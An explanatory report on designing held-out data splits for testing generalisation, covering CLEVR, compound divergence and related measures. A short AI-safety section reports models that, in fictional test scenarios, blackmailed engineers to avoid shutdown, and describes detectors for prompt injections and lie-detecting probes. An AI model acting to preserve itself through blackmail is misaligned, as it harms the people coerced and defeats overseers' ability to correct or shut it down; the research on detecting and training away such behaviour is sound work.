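# Designing held-out splits for tests of generalisation

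## What a held-out split is for

A held-out split divides data so that one chosen kind of case is missing from the training examples and present in the test examples. Machine learning researchers use such splits to find out whether a model can handle a kind of case it has not been trained on, rather than just new examples of familiar kinds. The practice grew out of the simpler random split, and most of its details make sense only once the reader knows which questions a random split can't answer.

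### Training, validation and test sets

In supervised learning, a researcher divides a collection of examples, each an input paired with its right answer, into three sets. Training adjusts the model's weights to fit the training set. The researcher uses the validation set to decide how fast the model should learn, how large it should be and when training should stop, among other things. These decisions also fit the model to the validation set, though more slowly than training fits it to the training set, so the researcher leaves the test set untouched until the end.

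Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) followed this routine exactly in *CLEVR*, a dataset of 100,000 computer-generated images with questions about them. They put 70,000 images in the training set and 15,000 each in the validation and test sets, tuned every model on the validation set, and ran each one on the test set once.

What does the resulting score mean? Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat it as an estimate. The researcher measures the empirical error, the average error on the n test items:

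$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here f is the model, x an input, y its right answer and ℓ a measure of how wrong the model's output is. The goal is to estimate the expected error, which is the average over everything the same source could produce. The average error on the test items is a fair estimate of it if the items are independent of the model (nobody trained on them), are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. A distribution here means a source of examples together with the frequency of each kind of example in it.

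Shuffling the data before dividing it is the usual way to meet the second condition. It also means that the training and test sets come from the same distribution. Such test data is called in-distribution (ID), though some papers write IID, for "independent and identically distributed". The estimate is sound, but only for that distribution.

### Why a random split is not enough

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, explain why the ID assumption, that test data comes from the training distribution, has served the field so well. Under this assumption, every correlation in the training data recurs in the test data with the same characteristics, so a model that relies on those correlations will stay accurate. The problem is that accidental correlations recur too, and a model that relies on them will also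 stay accurate.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task by using shape, position or the number of white pixels, which differed because the moons were smaller. All three rules also pass a test on randomly held-out pictures, which have the same layout as the training pictures. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere. Nothing in the training data singled out shape as the rule to learn, even though people looking at the pictures expect it.

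The same review describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that together with how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. A random split of the original scans would not have exposed this, because every hospital would have had scans in both the training and test sets.

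A random split can overstate how well a model will do on new data, even when the new data is not very different from the old. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared random splits with fresh samples from similar sources on seven language tasks, and the models did worse on the fresh samples in all seven. On one task, detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the language model BERT made 80% less error than random guessing on random splits but only 45% less on new samples. The ranking of systems could change too. A part-of-speech tagger with an extra output layer scored higher than the version without it on random splits (0.962 against 0.952) but lower on new text (0.927 against 0.930).

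Much newer models show the same weakness. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gathered 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained detectors for malicious prompts, including prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads. The detectors were linear probes, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. Fomin measured their AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. With random splits, the probes on one Llama model reached 0.996. When Fomin withheld one whole dataset at a time for testing, their AUC fell to 0.912, and across four models the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a probe could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the source. A separate classifier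 trained to name the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time. Mixed datasets also showed substantial drops, so the single-label datasets cannot be the whole explanation.

A random split is still a reasonable way to find out which of two models will do better on more of the same kind of data. Sculley and colleagues point to work on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which models tested on new images kept almost the same ranking they had on the old test set, even after years of heavy reuse. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluation in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* and came to much the same view, that the split should follow from the purpose of the test and no single choice is right for all purposes. Testing whether a model learned a rule, or only a regularity that a random split would leave in both halves, requires test examples on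 which the rule and the regularity give different answers.

### Withholding one combination

Test data is out-of-distribution (OOD) when its distribution differs from that of the training data in a stated way. The difference has to be stated because data can differ in many ways. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) sorted more than 400 papers on language models in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* and found six types of generalisation under test, including generalisation to new languages, new domains and new combinations of known parts. A model could do well on one type and badly on another, so whoever designs a split needs to name its generalisation demand, the one thing a model must do in the test that it was never shown in training.

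Suppose the demand is to handle a new combination of familiar properties. Take objects that come in two materials and three shapes, and withhold one cell of the grid:

| | Cube | Sphere | Cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Metal** | in training | in training | in training |
| **Rubber** | in training | in training | withheld |

The training data still contains many rubber objects, all cubes or spheres, and many cylinders, all metal. Rubber and cylinder form a held-out pair, meaning two attribute values that both appear in training but never on the same object.

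One model might learn to recognise material and shape separately and combine them. Another might in effect memorise a list of object types, such as "metal cube" and "rubber sphere", with no connection between the entries. Under a random split, all six types appear in both training and testing, so the two models can score exactly the same. If the rubber cylinder is withheld from training, the first model still has what it needs to identify it, but the second has no entry for it.

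Systematicity is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) lists it as one of five aspects of compositional skill. Another is productivity, the ability to handle inputs longer than any in training, so a test of systematicity should not include such inputs by accident.

A score on rubber cylinders alone is hard to interpret. If a model answers 80% of questions about them correctly, the missing 20% might come from the new combination or might simply be this model's usual error rate. Researchers therefore compare it with a score on familiar combinations:

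systematicity gap = OOD accuracy − ID accuracy

Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, give the example of a model with 95% accuracy on familiar pairs and 80% on the held-out one, a gap of −15 points. A model with 80% on both has a gap of zero, so it is more systematic than the first model but less accurate on familiar pairs. Readers therefore need both the gap and the accuracy.

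### CLEVR and CLEVR-HOPE

The grid above is a small part of CLEVR, a dataset Johnson and colleagues designed for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. They wanted to rule out the kind of success achieved by Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching.

Each CLEVR image is a rendered 3D scene with three to ten simple objects. Every object has four attributes:

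- size: small or large
- colour: one of eight
- material: shiny metal or matte rubber
- shape: cube, sphere or cylinder

That makes 96 possible kinds of object. A program generates about a million questions from 90 families of templates. Some are easy, such as "How many red things are there?", and others take several steps, such as asking for the size of the cylinder to the left of an object that is itself to the left of another. Each question has a small program that computes the answer from the known contents of the scene. The generator also evens out the answers within each family, so that a model gains little by guessing from the wording. In 2016 a model that never saw the images got about 50% on questions about size and 12.5% on questions about colour, which is chance level for two sizes and eight colours.

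A dataset like this suits held-out tests because its makers know exactly what is in every scene and question. With photographs and human-written text, someone would have to find all the rubber cylinders before holding them out.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues used this to build CLEVR-HOPE (CLEVR Held-Out Pair Evaluation), which has 29 held-out pairs. Four attributes can pair up in six ways, and the dataset has five held-out pairs for each way except size with material, which has only four possible combinations. Each held-out pair has four test sets and its own training set of about 560,000 image-question pairs, with the combination removed from both images and wording. Two of the test sets are complex, with scenes and questions like those in training. The other two are minimal, with a single object and a question about whether it matches a given pair of attributes. Each kind has an ID version,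 with familiar pairs only, and an OOD version, with the held-out pair.

In 2023 results for LXMERT, a transformer model that processes images and text together, the average gap on the complex tests settled at a drop of 5 to 6 points as the training sets grew with data of the same kind. A greater variety of combinations in training narrowed it. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found a similar dependence in image generators. Models trained on a quarter of the possible colour-shape combinations got 38.4% of the withheld ones right, while models trained on three quarters, with the same number of images, got 100%. A held-out pair can be easy or hard depending on what surrounds it in training, which is a reason to be wary of treating one gap as a fixed property of a model.

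Subtracting the OOD score from the ID score is simple, but the result can be misleading for several reasons. If the OOD items are also longer or more cluttered than anything in training, nobody can tell which novelty caused the drop. The withheld case can leak into training if rubber cylinders are removed from the training pictures but the phrase "rubber cylinder" still occurs in the training questions. The ID control, the test set that supplies the comparison score, may have questions that are easier for reasons unrelated to the held-out pair. Researchers may also have tuned on the test condition by trying many settings and keeping the one that scored best on rubber cylinders.

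### Held-out tests in AI safety

Safety researchers often need to claim that a result will hold in conditions they have not tried, and they need this type of test to support the claim. Fomin's detectors are one example, since attackers will not restrict themselves to the 18 datasets. Lie detection is another example. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports probes on Llama-3.3-70B that scored above 0.95 on the kind of lying they were trained on. One of them scored about 0.28 on other types of true and false statements, well below chance.

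When a model's behaviour is trained, the training data may be too similar to the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic dealt with models that, in fictional scenarios, blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training on similar scenarios lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but did not improve results on held-out audits, so the developers could no longer rely on the test to detect misbehaviour. Anthropic also trained models on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, a setting quite unlike the test. This matched the best reduction in misbehaviour from the similar scenarios with far less data, and did better on an automated audit.

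Distance from the training data mattered in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* too. The researchers trained models on stories about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The stories shifted the models' answers to multiple-choice questions close to the stories' content, but on more distant agentic tasks the models were indistinguishable from one trained without them.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) sets two criteria for the held-out benchmarks that check a fix. The benchmark must come from a different domain or use fresh scenarios, so that a method cannot pass by memorising. It must also involve the same mechanism of failure as the data used to develop the fix. Otherwise a method could fail because the benchmark tests a different problem, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the method does not generalise.

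## Deciding what must be familiar and what must be new

Whoever builds the split has to choose what stays the same as carefully as what changes. If the held-out combination is rubber cylinders, for example, a low score on them is evidence about that combination only if everything else in the test is familiar, including the lighting of the scenes and the vocabulary of the questions.

### Similar atoms, different compounds

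Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, put numbers on that choice. They break each example down into atoms, which are its basic parts, and compounds, which are the ways it combines those parts. A good split, in their account, follows two principles:

1. Every atom in the test set also occurs in the training set, and about as often.
2. The compounds in the test set differ as much as possible from those in the training set.

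They illustrate this with questions about films. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?" The verbs, names and question patterns are the same in both sets, and only their arrangement is new. The new arrangement, which the second principle requires, makes the test demanding. The first principle keeps the words and patterns familiar so that failures are easier to interpret, since a model that has rarely seen the word "produce" may fail for that reason alone.

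To measure both kinds of difference, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient, a measure of how much two distributions overlap:

$$C_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

Here p_k is the share of atom (or compound) k in the training set and q_k its share in the test set. The coefficient is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Divergence is 1 minus the coefficient, with a different α for each kind:

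$$D_A = 1 - C_{0.5}(\text{atoms}), \qquad D_C = 1 - C_{0.1}(\text{compounds})$$

The value of α determines how much a mismatch in frequency matters. An item that makes up 10% of both the test set and the training set adds 0.1 to the sum. If it makes up only 0.1% of the training set, it adds just 0.01 with α = 0.5, the value used for atom divergence, so atom divergence is high even though the item occurs in training. With α = 0.1, the value used for compound divergence, it still adds 0.063. Compound divergence therefore depends mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all, which suits a test of novel compounds.

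The splitting algorithm is greedy: it starts with an empty training set and an empty test set and adds examples to them in turn, each time picking the one that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It can also remove examples, which lowers the risk of getting stuck with a poor early choice. Some choices are random, including the first example, so a second run gives a different split with similar divergences. For the hardest version, which they call a maximum compound divergence (MCD) split, Keysers and colleagues sought the highest compound divergence they could get while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02.

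### What high compound divergence did to accuracy

Keysers and colleagues tried the method on Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a dataset they generated for the purpose. It has 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, each paired with a database query that the model must produce from the question. A program wrote the questions by applying 443 rules and recorded which rules it used for each one. The rules are the atoms, and the compounds are the patterns in which rules feed into one another. Keysers and colleagues gave little weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside one particular larger compound, to avoid counting the same novelty twice.

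They also split SCAN, an older dataset in which a model translates commands such as "turn left twice and jump" into a sequence of actions. They trained three kinds of network from scratch on each dataset. These are their accuracies from 2019, in per cent:

| Model | CFQ, random split | CFQ, MCD splits | SCAN, random split | SCAN, MCD splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
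| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

The MCD splits of CFQ had a compound divergence of about 0.7 and still left about 96,000 questions for training. One question that every model got wrong was "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for films. The training set had 1,432 questions of this type with two verbs and 909 with two objects, but none with both. The predicted query left out the condition that the director had edited M1.

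In splits with intermediate divergences, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. But the MCD splits also had an unintended difference in length, with training examples shorter on average than test examples. In the three CFQ splits, the average training query was between 73% and 84% as long as the average test query. The models made more errors on long sequences, and their wrong answers tended to be too short, so the length difference might have explained the whole result.

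Keysers and colleagues measured how well each property of a split predicted accuracy. Length ratios had an R² (the share of the variation accounted for) of 0.11 to 0.22, compared with 0.81 to 0.88 for compound divergence. Length is therefore a poor explanation of why some splits were harder than others, though it may still account for part of the drop within a given split. When they split CFQ by query length, the models did worse than the split's compound divergence would predict, which suggests that length adds a difficulty of its own.

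Compound divergence is less reliable as a general measure of difficulty. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) generated over a hundred variants of SCAN that differed in how many ways the grammar could build each kind of phrase. As that number grew, compound divergence and accuracy rose together, whereas in the 2019 results accuracy had fallen as compound divergence rose. A high compound divergence still shows that the test combinations are rare or absent in training, but it can't be used to predict a model's score on an unrelated dataset.

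The method also needs a record of how each example was generated, which doesn't exist for questions written by people. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) adapted the method to such questions by defining atoms and compounds only on the output side, where the queries follow a formal syntax. It also relaxed the first principle, so that each atom only has to appear once in training. These changes make the method usable on real data, but an atom can now appear once in training and often in the test, and a failure on it could be a failure to learn a rare word.

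### Measuring the rubber cylinder split

The calculations below apply these measures to withholding rubber cylinders. They are this report's own and simplify the method. The atoms are the two materials and three shapes. Each object contributes one material and one shape, and the only compounds are material-shape pairs.

Train on five of the six cells of the grid, equally often, and test only on the sixth:

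| Atom | Share in training | Share in test |
|---|---|---|
| Metal | 0.3 | 0 |
| Rubber | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cube | 0.2 | 0 |
| Sphere | 0.2 | 0 |
| Cylinder | 0.1 | 0.5 |

No test pair occurs in training, so compound divergence is 1, the maximum. Only rubber and cylinder contribute to the atom coefficient:

$$D_A = 1 - \left(\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.5} + \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.5}\right) \approx 1 - 0.54 = 0.46$$

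This is 23 times the limit that Keysers and colleagues set. Every test object is a cylinder, but only one training object in five is, so a model might do badly because it has seen few cylinders.

Changing the frequencies in training can't fix this. No training object is both rubber and a cylinder, so each contains at most one of the two test atoms, and the two together make up at most half of the training atoms. Even the best case, with each at a quarter, gives an atom divergence of about 0.29. It would also require training only on metal cylinders and rubber objects of other shapes. Every metal object would then be a cylinder, so the model could treat "metal" and "cylinder" as synonyms.

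The problem is clearest in a split that follows both principles perfectly. Suppose a model is trained on equal numbers of rubber spheres and metal cylinders, then tested on equal numbers of metal spheres and rubber cylinders. Each of the four atoms has a share of 0.25 in both sets, so atom divergence is 0, and compound divergence is 1. But material and shape are perfectly correlated in training, so a model that calls every shiny object a cylinder makes no training errors, and neither does one that uses the outline. The task may be underdetermined, meaning that the training data doesn't determine which rule the designer intended. The stars and moons example had the same problem, because position and shape predicted the label equally well.

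With more values per attribute, a split can avoid both problems. For example, with three colours and three shapes, a split could withhold red cubes, green spheres and blue cylinders, and train equally on the other six pairs. Atom divergence is then 0 and compound divergence is 1, yet each colour still appears with two shapes and each shape with two colours. This isn't possible for rubber and cylinder in CLEVR, which has only two materials, because withholding rubber cylinders leaves only metal ones. The metal cubes and spheres allow a model to learn that metal doesn't imply cylinder.

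Adding familiar objects to a scene also lowers the measured divergence. If a scene contains one rubber cylinder and five objects from the familiar cells, one from each, and atoms are counted over the whole scene, atom divergence drops to about 0.008, well under the limit, and compound divergence drops to about 0.15. These averages are lower only because they include the other objects, and the object the question is about is as unfamiliar as before. Anyone who reports a divergence should therefore state whether it covers the whole scene or only that object.

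### Is it fair to test what training leaves open?

Researchers disagree about how much the training data must establish for a test to be fair. Moisio and colleagues discuss a strict definition that Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019. Roughly, a training set is fair if a learner could memorise from it every pairing of an operation with a kind of input that the test requires. This definition can allow new words in a familiar role, but not a new structure in that role.

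COGS, a dataset of sentences paired with logical descriptions of their meaning, has tests of both kinds. In one, "hedgehog" is always a subject in training and an object in the test. In another, phrases like "the cake on the plate" are only objects in training but are subjects in the test, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." The strict definition rules out the second test. Moisio and colleagues think this goes too far. Critics point out, for example, that pretrained models do well on the test because they have seen such subjects before. In Moisio and colleagues' view, such evidence shows that the test is hard for a model trained only on COGS, not that the question has no proper answer.

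That seems right for COGS, where English grammar gives a definite answer, even if a learner that has seen only COGS would have to guess it. The argument is weaker for the swapped-pairs split, where a designer would be penalising a model for one of two equally good guesses. To guard against this, designers can check whether a simple wrong rule fits all the training data. If one does, a failure shows which rule the model tends to learn when the data allows more than one, and the designer should report it that way.

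### New combinations that do nothing new

The opposite mistake is to use a test that is less new than it looks. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply a sequence of functions to a string of letters. The functions included sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, and returning the most frequent letter. The test used sequences of functions that were absent from training.

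Different sequences of steps can give the same result. If the most frequent letter in a string is a vowel, it makes no difference whether the model filters out the consonants before or after finding the most frequent letter. A model that has learned one such sequence can answer for the other without combining anything. To catch even weak equivalences, Pruthi and colleagues grouped sequences that gave the same result on at least 1% of a sample of 1,000 inputs. They then measured the share of test sequences that had a training sequence in the same group. Among models that learned only from final answers, accuracy tracked that share closely and fell to near zero when the share was zero. In a related result, adding equivalent sequences to the fine-tuning data of Llama 3-8B, a pretrained model, improved its predictions of what unseen programs would output.

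The same can happen with rubber cylinders. If a scene contains only one cylinder, a model can answer "What colour is the rubber cylinder?" by finding the cylinder and ignoring its material, so the question doesn't require the new pairing of rubber and cylinder.

Pruthi and colleagues also treat familiarity as a matter of degree. A function may occur often in training but never as the first step. They measure this with

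$$D_{pos} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{KL}\big(P_{test}(T_j)\,\|\,P_{train}(T_j)\big)$$

where k is the number of steps, T_j is the function at step j, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows when the test often puts a function where training rarely did. A second measure does the same for neighbouring pairs of functions. Accuracy fell as these measures rose, even for models trained to write out the intermediate results. So a count of how often each atom occurs can miss something: the atom may be common in training and still turn up in an unfamiliar place in the test.

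### How close the nearest training example is

Divergence compares whole distributions. Another measure is how much each test item has in common with the training item most like it. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, point out that earlier papers differed widely in this overlap while all claiming to test compositional generalisation. In some, a test image shared only one relevant attribute with its nearest training image, and in others it shared all but one.

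Their compositional similarity index, c, makes the difference explicit. Take a test item, find the training item that matches it on the most attributes, and count the matches. The index is the smallest count that the split permits. With I attributes, it gives a ladder of difficulty:

- c = 0 is extrapolation, where some test items have only values that never occurred in training.
- c = 1 is what they call disentangled compositional generalisation. Each value is familiar, but some test items share only one value with any training item.
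- c from 2 to I − 1 is entangled compositional generalisation. A model can still succeed if it has merged some attributes into one, provided the merged combination occurred in training.
- c = I is ordinary ID testing.

Suppose a model treats shape and size as a single property, with "small cube" as one of its values. At c = 2 the model may still identify a small blue cube, because it has seen small cubes in other colours. At c = 1 it has seen no small cubes, so it has no such value to use.

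The index depends on which attributes the designer counts. If rubber cylinders are withheld from training, a small red rubber cylinder shares three of its four attributes with a small red metal cylinder in the training set, so c is 3 out of 4. If the designer counts only material and shape, c is 1 out of 2, which is also correct. A test on this one pair can't show whether the model has merged colour with size. A paper that reports c should also report I and the attributes counted.

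To build a split for a chosen c, Camposampiero and colleagues number each attribute's values and give each attribute a threshold. They go through every group of c + 1 attributes and move any item that reaches the threshold on all of them from training to the test set. They call the procedure orthotopic because it cuts orthotopes, boxes with any number of dimensions, out of the space of combinations. Their small example has five items with three attributes each: (0,3,2), (2,4,0), (3,4,2), (1,1,1) and (1,3,2). For the first two attributes, with thresholds 2 and 1, the procedure removes (2,4,0) and (3,4,2). The item (1,3,2) stays because its first value is too low. The same step is then repeated for the other pairs. The procedure needs only one training run per model, whereas withholding one pair at a time needs a run for every pair.

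They trained more than 5,000 models on six image datasets, adjusting the thresholds so that about 60% of the data remained for training at every level of c. These are some of their test accuracies, in per cent, on dSprites, a set of simple pictures with four relevant attributes (shape, size, and horizontal and vertical position):

| Model | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.0 | 24.7 | 88.3 | 84.8 |
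| ConvNeXt-Base (convolutional) | 0.0 | 35.2 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| Swin-Base (transformer) | 0.0 | 37.7 | 94.9 | 60.4 |
| A separate network for each attribute | 0.0 | 61.3 | 99.6 | 97.2 |

All four models scored above 99.9% on new pictures of familiar combinations at every level, so an in-distribution test would have made them look equally good. The large jump is between c = 1 and c = 2. This fits the idea that many of these models merge attributes, and the model with a separate network for each attribute does best at c = 1. Performance doesn't always improve with c, though, as Swin-Base did much worse at c = 3 than at c = 2. The zeros at c = 0 are less informative than they look, because these models choose among fixed labels and training never rewards choosing a label that never occurs.

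The pattern also held when Camposampiero and colleagues used photographs of a robot arm holding objects, corrupted labels in 10% of the training images and left two attributes unlabelled. ResNet-50 scored 0%, 38.1%, 57.8% and 75.2% as c rose from 0 to 3.

Scores on orthotopic splits were on average 11.6 points lower than scores on splits that withhold one pair at a time. Part of that gap is unrelated to c, because the orthotopic splits removed 40% of the data from training and the pairwise splits removed only 10%. In both this study and that of Keysers and colleagues, the researchers tuned their models on familiar combinations.

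### Four kinds of split

A split by combination is one of several options, and each has its own notion of what is familiar:

| Split by | What stays familiar | What is new | Example with CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | Each value | A pairing of values | Rubber cylinders |
| Unseen value | The other attributes | A value | Purple objects, if no training object is purple |
| Length | The individual steps | How many there are | A question with more steps than any in training |
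| Domain | The task | Where the items come from | Photographs in place of rendered scenes |

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, built several held-out splits from the same images. The composition split withholds a corner of the space of combinations. The interpolation split withholds values between familiar ones, such as medium-sized hearts when training has small and large ones, and the extrapolation split withholds values beyond the familiar range. They trained more than 2,000 models, and accuracy was mostly lower on all three splits than on a random split.

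Their closer look at extrapolation shows why it helps to score each attribute separately. When a heart was larger than any in training, the models tended to predict a size within the range they had seen, pulled towards the training average. They predicted familiar attributes, such as the heart's position, about as well as on the random split, though their predictions varied more. An overall score would have hidden that most of the error came from size.

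A split that changes only length is hard to design. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) includes a length split for list-manipulation programs, with training programs of one to four lines and test programs of five. It has separate splits for programs that mix two groups of operations never combined in training, and for programs that use the two groups in reverse order. This separation is sensible because longer programs can also contain more unfamiliar combinations. Keysers and colleagues' measurements on SCAN support this. Splitting by output length gave a compound divergence of 0.44, and splitting by input length raised atom divergence to 0.106, five times their limit. A model may fail on such a split because of length, combinations or rare atoms.

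One remedy is to make one of the new things familiar and test again. *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) does this for models that predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. Some of its tests have longer chains or different chemical groups than the training data, and also require the model to combine fragments in a way it has never seen. An augmented training set adds the missing lengths or groups but no examples of the new combination. If errors stay high, the missing lengths or groups are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

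Splits by domain can keep the question fixed and change the material, or do the reverse. *Mat-Pref* (2026), a benchmark on inorganic materials, does both. One test withholds three families of material. One of these, the halide perovskites, has the same crystal layout as a family in training but different elements, so a designer can tell fairly precisely what changed. The other test uses families from training but asks about their band gap, a property that the training questions never cover for those materials. If a model passes only one of the tests, the designer can tell whether it struggles with new materials or with new questions about familiar ones, which a single mixed test couldn't show.

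### When the new category resembles an old one

Domains and categories often have no list of attributes from which to compute c, and "new" can mean almost anything. For example, a split could count cups as new even though they are effectively familiar to a model trained on mugs.

Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Splits Are Equal*, measured how much this matters. They used 1,854 kinds of object and 211 attributes, such as having four legs, which dogs and chairs share. For each attribute they trained a simple classifier on the internal representations of an image model, using some of the objects, and tested it on the rest. They compared a random division of objects with four that increasingly kept similar objects on the same side:

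- A language model picked out near-duplicates such as cup and mug, and these went into the training set.
- The objects most similar to some other object, judged by the image model Swin-V2, went into the training set.
- An algorithm sorted all the objects into clusters, and each cluster went to one side or the other.
- Whole categories from a human-made list, such as containers, went to one side or the other.

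Each classifier's score was its F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, minus the F1 expected from guessing. The image model SigLIP scored 45 on the random split, then 43.7, 42.8, 39.9 and 32.1 on the other four. Swin-V2's score fell from 43.2 to 25.1. The splits differed only in which objects the classifier could learn from; the dataset's objects and attributes stayed the same.

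They also checked whether a classifier did better on attributes concentrated in one category, as four legs are in mammals, since that would suggest it was recognising the category rather than the attribute. The correlation between performance and concentration was 0.37 on the random split, 0.12 on the split by cluster and 0.06 on the split by whole category. Removing near-duplicates from the random split lowered it only to 0.36. The language model had grouped only 12% of the objects as near-duplicates, so the rest could still have close relatives on the other side of the split.

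The low score on whole categories may come partly from having less training data for the attribute itself, which would again violate the first principle of Keysers and colleagues. The categories are large, so withholding them makes it hard to keep an attribute equally common in training and test, and some attributes occur in only one category. Clusters avoided much of this problem and kept the correlation low, which is why Fircă and colleagues prefer them. Whichever grouping a designer uses, a score on an unseen category is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the nearest training category was.

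## Removing a combination from both the text and the images

A rubber cylinder can turn up in the image of a training item or in its question and answer, so withholding it takes two filters. There are four cases:

| | The image shows a rubber cylinder | The image shows none |
|---|---|---|
| **The question names the pair** | "What colour is the rubber cylinder?" (red) | "Are there any rubber cylinders?" (no) |
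| **The question doesn't name it** | "How many cylinders are there?" (two) | "What shape is the rubber thing?" (sphere) |

### What a model can learn from each case

Items that both show and name the pair teach it directly, and nobody building a held-out split would leave them in.

Items that show a rubber cylinder without naming it are easier to overlook. If a scene contains one metal cylinder and one rubber one, the answer to "How many cylinders are there?" is two, and a model that looks at the image can reach that answer only by counting the rubber one. Training therefore corrects the model whenever it fails to treat a rubber cylinder as a cylinder. "How many rubber things are there?" does the same for the material. After enough of these questions, the only new thing in the test is the phrase "rubber cylinder". Questions about something else, such as the cubes, don't provide this correction,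 but any part of the model that learns from images still processes the rubber cylinder.

The opposite problem arises when a designer filters the images but not the questions, so the pair appears in the text but never in the images. If no training scene contains a rubber cylinder, the answer to "Are there any rubber cylinders?" is always "no", and the answer to "How many rubber cylinders are there?" is always zero. A model can learn these answers from the wording alone, and it will then fail when a test image does contain a rubber cylinder. That failure will look like a lack of systematicity even though the training data caused it. The leaked questions could also help the model by giving its language component practice with the two words together, so the designer can't tell whether the OOD score is too low or too high.

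Models can learn patterns like this. In 2016, Johnson and colleagues trained a model without images, and it got 60% on existence questions, compared with 50% for always giving the most common answer. They suspected that it was using the length of the description, because longer descriptions such as "large red cube" match fewer objects, so the answer is more often "no". A phrase whose answer is always "no" is a much stronger cue.

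The designer wants to keep items that neither show nor name the held-out pair. In these items, "What shape is the rubber thing?" still never has the answer "cylinder". No filter can remove this regularity, because it follows directly from the combination being missing. The test partly measures whether a model treats it as a rule about the world.

### CLEVR-CoGenT filtered only the images

Johnson and colleagues made an early held-out split for CLEVR, called CLEVR-CoGenT (for Compositional Generalization Test). It has two versions of the data:

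- In Condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan.
- In Condition B, cubes and cylinders swap palettes.

The CLEVR dataset includes a Compositional Generalization Test (CoGenT) with two conditions. In Condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. Condition B swaps the two sets of colours. Spheres can have any of the eight colours in both conditions. A model trains on 70,000 images and about 700,000 questions from Condition A, then takes tests in both conditions. The training images therefore lack eight of the 24 colour-shape pairs, though each colour still appears on two shapes.

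In 2016 the best model tested, which used attention to focus on parts of the image, correctly answered 85% of questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders in Condition A and 51% in Condition B. All the models did about equally well in both conditions on the colour of spheres, so the drop came from the swapped shapes rather than from a general difference between the two sets of images. The attention model's accuracy also fell from 90% to 81% on questions about what cubes and cylinders were made of, while the other models had no such gap.

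Recent image models still lose accuracy on new combinations. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) used scenes in the style of CLEVRTex, a variant of CLEVR with richer textures and 192 possible kinds of object. They reserved 20% of the kinds for testing and made three training sets, each with roughly half as many kinds as the one before. A transformer trained on features from DINOv2, a pretrained image model, scored 85.4% on the reserved kinds with the largest training set, 70.3% with the next and 55.4% with the smallest. These figures aren't directly comparable with CoGenT's, because each withheld kind combines three attributes, whereas CoGenT's withheld combinations have two.

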